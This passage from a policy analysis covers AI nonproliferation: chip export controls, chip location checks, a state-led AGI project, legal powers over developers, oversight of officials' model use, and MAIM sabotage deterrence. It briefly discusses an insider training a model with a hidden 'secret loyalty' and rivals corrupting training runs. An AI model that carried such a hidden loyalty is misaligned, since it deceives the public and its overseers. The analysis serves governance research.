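| One provider, 100 days, 16-bit | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1/190 |
| One provider, 100 days, 8-bit | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1/96 |
| One provider, one year, 16-bit | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1/53 |
| Ten providers, 100 days, 16-bit | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1/19 |
| Ten providers, one year, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1/2.6 |

The cases with ten providers would be difficult to carry out. Ten sites training one model would work as a single pool, so they would probably count as linked, but each provider might not know that the others were involved. Barnett suggests internet companies could look for the data traffic such training produces, although a competent opponent might disguise it. The customer could more easily use the ten rentals separately, for experiments, preparing training data or serving users, and keep its own chips at home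 for the main run. Each provider would also need other customers, since a restricted company may not use more than half of a data centre's capacity without a licence.

A restricted company renting just under the threshold from a single provider could, without a licence, complete a run the size of the one behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate) in about 224 days with 16-bit numbers or 112 days with 8-bit numbers. The rule may prevent the company from renting enough computing power for a record-breaking run, but the company could still train a model that would have been within months of the frontier in early 2026. As methods improve, the permitted cluster could also train better models each year. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to make the rule equally restrictive, and each reduction would require more small data centres to investigate their customers.

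### Checks built into chips

A chip could help to enforce the rules itself. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted computer at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

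Suppose a buyer claims to have installed a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a checking computer in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but he cannot make it look closer because he cannot speed up the signal.

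A smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and leave a device in Malaysia that uses it to respond to location checks, or he could disconnect the chip so that it doesn't respond at all. Location checks therefore need tamper-resistant keys and some penalty for failing to respond, such as a refusal to sell the owner more chips. They also do not show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia would pass even if it spent every hour training a model for a company in Shenzhen.

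Checks on how chips are used would be more ambitious. A chip could count its operations and stop at a set limit until the owner obtained a new licence key, or it could be designed not to connect to clusters above a certain size. Barnett would like monitoring to distinguish training from inference without revealing too much about the owner's business. If governments did not trust such monitoring, he expects them to demand to see everything the chips were doing or, as a last resort, to have the chips switched off and let inspectors confirm it.

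Most of this is still only proposed. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A compulsory scheme would need new legislation or a new rule. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, two such bills were still pending in the Senate in mid-November 2026. One would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and the other would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American equipment controls. These bills and the House's bill on remote access will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

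A requirement for new chips would cover most computing power fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired old chips, chips with the check would provide 60 per cent of total AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. The chips without it would still amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, far more than anyone needs to run a stolen model. Foreign buyers might also resist, since a government that fears remote shutdown has a reason to buy a competitor's product. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in one of its chips, which the company denied.

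### Whether controls strengthen China's own industry

Nvidia has long argued that restrictions on its exports promote rival hardware, software and standards, particularly Chinese ones. In 2025 Huang described China as "right behind us", according to *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but the mechanism is real. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets orders it would otherwise have lost and can spend the money on better chips and software.

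Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Chinese chipmakers were limited more by production capacity than by demand. Chinese buyers obtained several hundred thousand smuggled chips and rented others abroad, although they could buy Huawei's legally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two main obstacles. Equipment controls make it more expensive for China to manufacture enough chips, and the software for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and badly documented. Epoch expects developers to prefer Western chips, where available, for at least the next few years. It acknowledges that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on paper and that developers can train on it at extra cost when they have to. Beijing began large subsidies for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so some substitution would have happened without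 them.

Chip controls encourage substitution by giving Chinese manufacturers more customers, while equipment controls limit what those manufacturers can make. A government that allowed chip sales to China but withheld equipment would slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers and immediately give Chinese AI developers more computing power. That might make sense for a government planning ten years ahead, but it would be a poor choice for a project whose lead was likely to last a year or two, because rivals would get the extra chips when denying them mattered most.

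Whether scarcity leads to more efficient methods is harder to judge. Moonshot's success with so little compute is consistent with this, but a developer with more chips can test more ideas and can also use any efficient method that others publish. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips troubled his company more than any lack of money, and he was presumably better placed than most to know whether the shortage was helping. The controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories' progress more than they helped it, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe what the laboratories would have achieved with unlimited chips.

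### What a state-led project would add

A state-led project could try to restrict other developers by taking most of the available chips itself, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, but the number of chips makes this difficult. A run on 100,000 H100s would use only half a per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Even if the project took 95 per cent of them, the remaining million would be enough for ten runs of that size, or a hundred runs on 10,000 chips each.

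Renting the 9 million H100-equivalents on the market for a year would also cost about $240 billion at $3 an hour each, nearly 50 times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission. The project would have to keep buying as new capacity came into use, and most of the chips would not serve its own research. A legal limit on large training runs would restrict other developers at far less cost, so taking chips makes sense mainly as a way to supply the project.

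As a very large customer, the project could require tamper-resistant keys and location checks in every chip it bought, even though the market has not demanded them. That could give manufacturers a reason to build these features into all their products. The project could also give enforcement officers intelligence on front companies that would never reach Nvidia's sales staff.

State ownership would not resolve the conflicts of interest that have weakened the existing controls. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its November rule, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of division within the government. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. The government has also taken a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. A president in charge of an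 AI project would still have to weigh the project's lead against trade, revenue and relations with Beijing.

The project's demand for chips could also lose it the cooperation it needs from allies. The few factories that would supply it also supply American cloud companies, allied governments, universities and hospitals. If the project got priority, Dutch and Japanese companies might wait longer for chips while Washington was asking their governments to give up equipment sales to China. The January 2026 rule protects American customers, but not allies, from delays caused by sales to China. According to Head Topics, Trump threatened in November to ban American technology companies from building data centres abroad. An ally that expected to lose access to American computing would have good reason to stockpile chips while it could, which would leave the project with more chips to track.

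## Other AI developers in the same country

After a state-led project began, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would keep operating, with their own weights and clusters and most of the people who know how to train the next model. By the formula for independent development, a company that started with a tenth of the project's compute and doubled it every year would match the project's first model in roughly nine to 15 months. Hiring a few people from the project would shorten that. Even if the company had no bad intentions, a spy could copy its weights, a foreign laboratory could distil its model, or its managers could decide to publish. A government that wants to contain a capability therefore needs a policy for private developers too.

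### Merging, licensing, capping or leaving them alone

The government could merge the leading companies, putting their models, staff and chips under one management. It could license them, so that each stays independent but must meet conditions on security and customers and get permission to train or release a model above a set level. It could cap the size of training runs outside the project. Or it could leave the companies under ordinary law, with an occasional order or request, as the United States mostly did in 2026.

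| Response | Theft of weights | Staff and know-how | Customers who misuse or distil a model | Open release | Training an equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Fewer sites to guard, once old copies are gone | People who refuse to join keep what they know | Project chooses the users | Project decides | New companies can still try |
| License | Security conditions at every site | Clearances possible, but staff can change employers | Customer checks as a condition | Licensing authority can refuse | Only with approval |
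| Cap training | No effect on existing models | Research continues below the cap | No effect on models below the cap | No effect on models below the cap | Slower, until methods improve |
| Leave alone | Each company's own security | Free movement | Each company's own terms | Each company decides | Unrestricted |

A merger binds only the companies that take part. An engineer who declines to join can raise money and start a new company, so the government would also need a licensing law or a cap. The project would also have to find the merged companies' old checkpoints and backups and destroy or guard all of them.

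A cap on training compute has to fall as methods improve if it is to keep limiting models to the same level of ability. Suppose that Congress forbade private training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a run at the cap two years later would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Congress would by then have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which some 3,500 chips can perform in 90 days. If the improvement were tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP, or about 320 chips running for 90 days, and the law would then restrict universities and medium-sized firms that Congress did not have in mind when it passed the law. A cap also does nothing about a dangerous model that a company trained before the law took effect.

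Licensing covers the most routes while leaving companies in business. It needs officials who understand the models about as well as the applicants do. Such officials would be hard to hire because AI jobs pay so well.

### What American law allows

American law gives a president many ways to influence a company but few ways to take one over. The usual starting point is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put defence orders first, allocate scarce supplies and pay for new production. It is disputed whether the government could use the Act to claim most of the country's AI chips. The power to set priorities excludes employment contracts, so the government might use it to commandeer time on a cluster but could not use it to make the engineers work. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

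Recent administrations have used the Defense Production Act largely to spend money. In October 2026 the Trump administration drew on it for funds to increase petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Such a broad definition would help a president who wanted to apply the Act to AI, but a history of subsidies is a poor precedent for a seizure.

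In the best-known attempt at a seizure, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary in April 1952, during the Korean War, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized an AI laboratory on his own authority would face the same objection. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allows the government to take possession of a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, but the provision covers "articles or materials", which describes chips better than research.

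Emergency economic powers mainly apply to dealings that involve foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could probably use it to stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in the United States, which the November chip rule does not cover. It gives him little power over an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers.

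Contracts cause the least legal trouble. A developer could accept the security rules of the contractor model and give the government a veto over release in return for money, computing power or intelligence support. But any developer can decline, and a contract binds only those who sign it.

Buying the companies would avoid a fight over seizure but would be very expensive. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At those prices, 51 per cent of both would cost about $1.7 trillion, nearly 350 times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, and the purchase would not include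 Google, Meta or xAI. The buyer would also take on Anthropic's reported commitment to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which cannot be cancelled.

The government can afford small stakes in AI developers, but they bring little control. It invested $8.9 billion in Intel in 2025 for about 9.9 per cent of the company's shares and got no seat on the board. Trump told TIME "I might" when asked whether he would do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, CoinGape reported. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent, but a stake of that size wouldn't let the government order the company to move its model weights to a guarded site.

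If Congress authorised a taking, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation, which normally means market value. The government would have to pay for more than buildings and chips. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, and a laboratory would surely claim that its weights and training methods qualify. Restricting what owners may do with their property costs the government much less. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took, and they usually award nothing. A licensing law would therefore probably cost the Treasury little beyond its administration. A cap might also cost little, although one that destroyed a company's main business would invite a long lawsuit.

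### Control through many partial measures

These obstacles are one reason some AI governance researchers expect "soft nationalization" instead of a takeover. They think the government will add measures one at a time as it becomes concerned about particular dangers. It might station an official in each laboratory, require security clearances for certain staff, require its approval for large training runs, vet customers or take a seat on a company's board. Together, these measures could satisfy most security concerns without changing who owns the companies, so the government would turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

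Events in 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. In June the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request. The November rule on rented computing followed. The executive branch did all this without a new act of Congress.

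Controls that develop in this way may have no published design. In August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to discuss frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement. Their complaint is valid on security grounds as well as fairness, because a developer can hardly follow a security rule it has not seen, and thieves look for the least protected copy.

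Hastings-Woodhouse describes almost the opposite arrangement. She assumes that the government has already centralised development, takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to make the project safe. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, based partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, but hers could forbid the project to train or use a model. The technical teams would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue before and after the first stage of training, before staff began to use the model, and each time the model was to receive access to more systems or computing power. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but a longer halt would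 need more senior approval.

The two approaches differ mainly in who has to agree beforehand. Under her design, Congress gives the board its powers, and everyone knows what they are before the project reaches a dangerous model. Under soft nationalisation, the president can start immediately with existing powers, but each measure rests on its own statute, faces its own lawsuit and can disappear with the next administration. Partial measures also leave the weights at several companies, so the government has to secure the weights at each one. A government could combine the two approaches by putting such a board over several licensed companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, mentions a similar possibility, in which a central body approves the training of significantly more capable models and the developers stay separate.

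Some people favour planning for a single project because they think rising training costs will leave only one developer anyway. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two developers can split the market and both profit.

### Whether one project would be safer than several

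Supporters of a merger argue that fewer sites are easier to guard, that developers can be more cautious when they face less competition, and that a single authority can withhold a dangerous model from release.

The argument about guarding depends on numbers that nobody knows, but a thought experiment can show which of them matter. In it, ten developers each have one site, and each site has, as before, an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. The government then builds a very secure site that would have a 1 per cent chance under the same pressure.

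| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 5 per cent each | 40% |
| The same ten, plus the state site at 1 per cent | 41% |
| Ten developers under strict security rules, at 1 per cent each | 10% |
| The state site alone, at 1 per cent | 1% |
| The state site alone, if attackers' extra effort raises its risk to 15 per cent | 15% |

If the government opens its own site and leaves the ten companies alone, the risk of theft rises slightly. If it forces all ten to match its own security, the risk falls by three-quarters without a merger. If it closes the ten companies and keeps only the state site, the risk falls to 1 per cent, provided thieves try no harder than before.

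Attackers would probably try harder against a national project, and Forethought adds that they might attack earlier, before the project's defences were ready. The single site is a better choice than ten loosely guarded developers unless its own risk exceeds 40 per cent, but that threshold falls to just under 10 per cent if the ten are well guarded. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, however many organisations there are, so a very large project might start with a risk well above 1 per cent.

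The answer also depends on how many of the ten developers have a model as good as the best, because a theft from a merged project always yields the country's best model, while a theft from one of the ten may not. If one developer is far ahead and the thieves want only its model, the other nine hardly matter, and the single site becomes the worse choice once its risk exceeds 5 per cent. If three developers share the lead, the threshold is 14 per cent.

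However much a criminal group wants to steal from the state site, it is limited by its skills, whereas a large state can assign more people and wait. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to reduce the spread of dangerous models to weaker actors than to prevent theft by China. That seems right, and it means the case for merging is stronger if the government mainly fears terrorists than if it mainly fears a rival state.

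A merged project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so its managers could delay a model that worried them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could also set one threshold for stopping, without worrying that the least careful company would benefit from the others' restraint. Separate companies find it difficult to coordinate such restraint even when they want to. In 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for a slower pace, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring.

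A government would probably found the project to stay ahead of China, so its leaders would find it hard to justify a pause at home, even with a comfortable lead. China might also respond to the project by speeding up. On the other hand, Forethought notes that pooling the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution later. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could use up that gain. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their competitors. A licensing authority could slow every developer at once while keeping some of these benefits.

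Giving one authority control over release would remove the danger that comes from many developers deciding separately. If ten developers had the same dangerous model and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance of publication would be about 40 per cent. The authority would not have to own the developers, because a regulator with a veto could stop all ten. An owner that withholds its best model from everyone else could also use it for its own advantage. A company that did this would lose customers to competitors, but a sole project would have no competitors, and few outsiders would know enough to show that its stated reasons were false.

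Forethought concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. The balance is closer if only nonproliferation is considered. A single well-guarded site would offer some extra protection against less capable thieves, but strict security rules and a veto over release would achieve most of the same effect while keeping the companies separate. A merger becomes much more attractive if the government can secure one site but not ten companies, and Forethought lists this possibility among the ways its judgement could be wrong.

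### Who inside the state may use the models

A policy of keeping dangerous capabilities from people who should not have them has to restrict officials too. If the project's model could break into most computer systems, a president could use it to read his opponents' messages, a police force could use it on journalists, and a manager in the project could use it to become very hard to dismiss. None of them would have to steal the model. Ackerman wants to nationalise the companies because he does not trust "oligarchs" with what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Nationalisation would transfer the models from those owners to whoever controls the executive branch.

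Forethought explains why a single project makes the extreme case, a seizure of power, easier. No other organisation in the country would have a comparable model to resist with. The project would also depend closely on one president, and an insider could more easily give the model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If there were several developers, rival experts would have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty.

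The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would not fill the gap. She limits its role as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves the strategic use of the models to other officials. The board could therefore approve a model as safe and have no say if an agency used it against the wrong people. She lists internal power grabs among the crises the project should prepare for, but treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her scope.

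Courts could approve the most intrusive uses of AI in advance. The United States has had a secret court for national security surveillance since 1978, and it usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. The inspector general had access to files that the judges had not seen, so a court for AI use would need an inspector with similar access from the beginning.

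Congress could fund the project one year at a time and make the money depend on reports about who used the models and for what. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress every six months, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and a public version follows within 60 days. For an AI project, she suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

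These offices are less independent in practice than they appear. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. That June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse models her board. A president who wanted to misuse the project would have good reason to dismiss its inspectors first.

The project could log every request with the name of the person who made it, and send another office a copy of the log that the project's managers cannot alter or erase. Suppose that officials send the model a million requests a day and inspectors read a random one in 1,000. If an official makes 200 improper requests, there is an 82 per cent chance that the inspectors will read none of them. Reading one in 100 lowers that chance to 13 per cent, but the inspectors would then have to read 10,000 requests a day. At three minutes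 a request, that would take about 60 people. A second AI model could do the first sorting, provided that the people who might misuse the first model had not also trained the second.

The government could also divide the authority to use the model. Suppose running it without safeguards requires keys from three of five officials, and each official has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least three would go along is 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one official had the only key. This protection largely disappears if a president chooses all five for their loyalty. Congress could try to have different institutions appoint them, but the courts generally do not let Congress control the officers who carry out the law.

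Forethought suggests a more drastic division, in which the project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It also suggests requiring a leading developer that threatens to pull away from the rest to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. Both ideas would preserve other centres of power, but would again leave several companies holding model weights.

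The conflict with nonproliferation may be smaller than it appears. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, the weights it had to sell would be about a year behind. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind. If that remained true, stealing the weights sold to companies would give a thief little beyond what anyone could download. A secret project that was much further ahead would give away more, but would also most need a check. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful enough, and has seen no plan that it considers robust.

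### The White House accord and the state laws

The accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 creates none of these controls. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and use, particularly for risks involving cyber attack, biology and chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to assess it independently, and a committee of each company's board is to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor.

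The accord also addresses a different danger from proliferation. Its controls concern what a model can do and whether it breaks into systems by itself. They may reduce misuse by customers, but the four layers include nothing specific on stolen weights, departing staff, open release or the size of training runs. A company could therefore keep every promise and still publish a model that the government wants to contain.

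No one has clear power to enforce the accord. Clayton told CNBC in October that his Super Intelligence Force had set out "a protocol and path" for ensuring the companies implement it, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress's authority, the Hindustan Times reported. The promises could gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) predicts that such commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim of a cyberattack might then argue in court that a developer without an outside auditor had been careless.

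The Commerce Department's order in June had the effect of halting a deployment, so Common Dreams goes too far in claiming that the United States has no legal authority to halt a dangerous one. But the department relied on a rule about foreigners, and it would have had much more trouble stopping a model that a company offered only to Americans.

State laws are compulsory, so they are stronger than the accord on the subjects they cover. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and California is creating a process for validating AI auditors. Congress was considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with similar provisions on risk management, governance and outside evaluation. These laws make private developers more open, whereas a nonproliferation policy would require them to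 disclose less to the public and more to the government.

If the federal government absorbed the leading laboratories, the reporting and audit duties that states now impose on them would probably no longer apply to the country's most capable models, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress consents. Congress would have to write replacements into the law creating the project.

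## Rival states and allies

Even if Congress gave a state-led project every domestic power it asked for, much of the outcome would depend on other governments. Some have developers that can train similar models, or companies that make the machines and memory chips the project would need. A few could attack the project if they feared it enough.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and from rivals

Nonproliferation plans often aim to keep advanced AI from both rival states and terrorists, and other governments see these two aims very differently. China would resist an American attempt to deny it advanced AI, but it has good reason to help keep the same capabilities from terrorists, since an engineered pathogen would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones. Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had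 discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

Rivals have cooperated on nonproliferation before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s while aiming missiles at each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will want each other to keep track of high-end chips, just as the United States wants Russia to know where Russia's plutonium is.

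Trying to hold back a rival can make it harder to get that rival's help in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Open-weight models are the clearest case. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, so the United States needs Beijing's help to keep terrorists from getting dangerous capabilities through them. If the project reached a dangerous biological capability and a Chinese developer published a model with the same capability seven months later, terrorists would then have it too, however well the project guarded its own weights.

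Washington could delay the Chinese developer until month 12 by tightening its chip controls. If Beijing responded by refusing to restrict open release, terrorists would get the capability that same month. If the two governments instead agreed to prevent the open release of models with this capability, terrorists would have to wait for a developer in a third country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up with a paused United States and China. Compared with tighter controls, the agreement would shorten the lead over China from 12 months to seven but roughly double the time before terrorists catch up.

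China might refuse such an agreement whatever the United States did about chips, or it might restrict dangerous releases for its own reasons. But rivalry has cut short cooperation against terrorism before. From the early 1990s the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, mainly to keep it from thieves and terrorists. Russia ended most of this work in late 2014, after it annexed Crimea and Western countries imposed sanctions, even though the material was no less dangerous than before.

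### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. They therefore expect rivals to go further than withdrawing cooperation and threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack it could not survive.

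Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and adds that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

MAIM works only if rivals can see the project, can disable it, and would do so before it gave its owner a decisive advantage.

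Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can detect a project because its data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a government cannot easily put them underground. Spies can learn the rest, because security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja say the project's physical needs also allow rivals to disable it. A rival could corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's control systems, block the supply of chips or, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to be willing to do this, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology and need little encouragement to include AI.

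Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be a mistake. Rivals could easily find its data centres and would know what they were for. Many of the researchers the project would need have family in rival countries, and others could not get a clearance. Protecting it against a superpower's spies and missiles would take money and time away from research. They recommend concentrating on security against terrorists and insiders (security level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale) before attempting level 5.

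Critics doubt that sabotage would delay a project for long. If each cyberattack stopped the main site for three weeks, a rival would need about 17 successful attacks to delay the project by a year, and the defenders would learn from each one. A missile strike would do far more damage, since the owner would have to rebuild the site and replace the chips, but it would also be an act of war. The attacks that a rival could risk repeating would probably cause too little delay. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could deny a state progress, although it agrees that states would take some action.

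The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raise another objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja: a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A rival can start with mild interference and increase it step by step, which they call an escalation ladder. It can reserve its worst threats for the most dangerous methods, which gives the project a reason to choose safer ones. The project also has to spend on defence even if nobody attacks. This reply is reasonable, but slowing and steering a determined project is much less than the name MAIM implies.

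The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development done entirely without people. A laboratory would probably approach this gradually, with models doing more of the work each month, and the last stage would look the same as the first from a satellite. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that the process could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.

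They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival could cross the line into autonomous research without outsiders knowing, or appear to have crossed it while still well short.

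Critics also fear that sabotage would escalate into war. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack in any case, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which could make a government more willing to order one. Even under such norms, an American president would find it hard not to treat a strike on a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States.

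### Security that hides progress

Security that stops a rival from stealing the weights also stops it from seeing how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are easy to count but an unreliable measure of progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also be surprised by a new method that needed few chips, as many officials were by DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Each side would have reason to spread false information about its progress, and the United States would find it harder to spy on Chinese laboratories than China would on American ones.

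If nobody outside a project knew it existed, rivals could not sabotage it or deter it with threats. Other governments would learn of it only when its owner used what it had built. Any government that thought such a secret project possible would have to worry about it constantly, whether or not one existed. With no known site to attack, that government could only speed up its own research, spy more aggressively, or threaten something larger, such as the chip supply or the rival state itself.

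A real project could not hide so completely, because its electricity use and its recruitment of well-known researchers would probably give it away. But a project at SL5 might hide its progress while everyone knew its location. That could be more dangerous than complete secrecy, because a rival would know where to attack without knowing whether it needed to.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A rival puts the chance that the project is close to a decisive advantage at 15 per cent. It considers being dominated ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, so it attacks whenever it puts the chance above 10 per cent. The table shows what would happen, on average, in 100 such situations.

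| What the rival can see | Attacks when the project was close | Mistaken attacks | Breakthroughs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the project is, but nothing about its progress | 15 | 85 | 0 |
| Unreliable signs (present in 80% of cases when it is close and 20% when it is not) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Reliable signs (95% and 2%) | 14 | 2 | 1 |

With no information, the rival's estimate stays at 15 per cent and it always attacks. A more patient rival that accepts a 20 per cent chance would never attack in the first row and would miss all 15 breakthroughs. Secrecy therefore protects the project if the rival is patient but endangers it if the rival is frightened. Reliable information is better for both sides in most of these cases, because the project suffers fewer mistaken attacks and the rival misses fewer real threats.

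Barnett and Scher write that a stable balance of threats would need security strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, but at that level a capable state could also steal the weights. Arnold makes the same point about spying, since an agent placed to measure progress can usually copy the methods too. A project that wants to keep its models from China could not accept security this weak.

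*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. A rival would no longer have milder options to try first.

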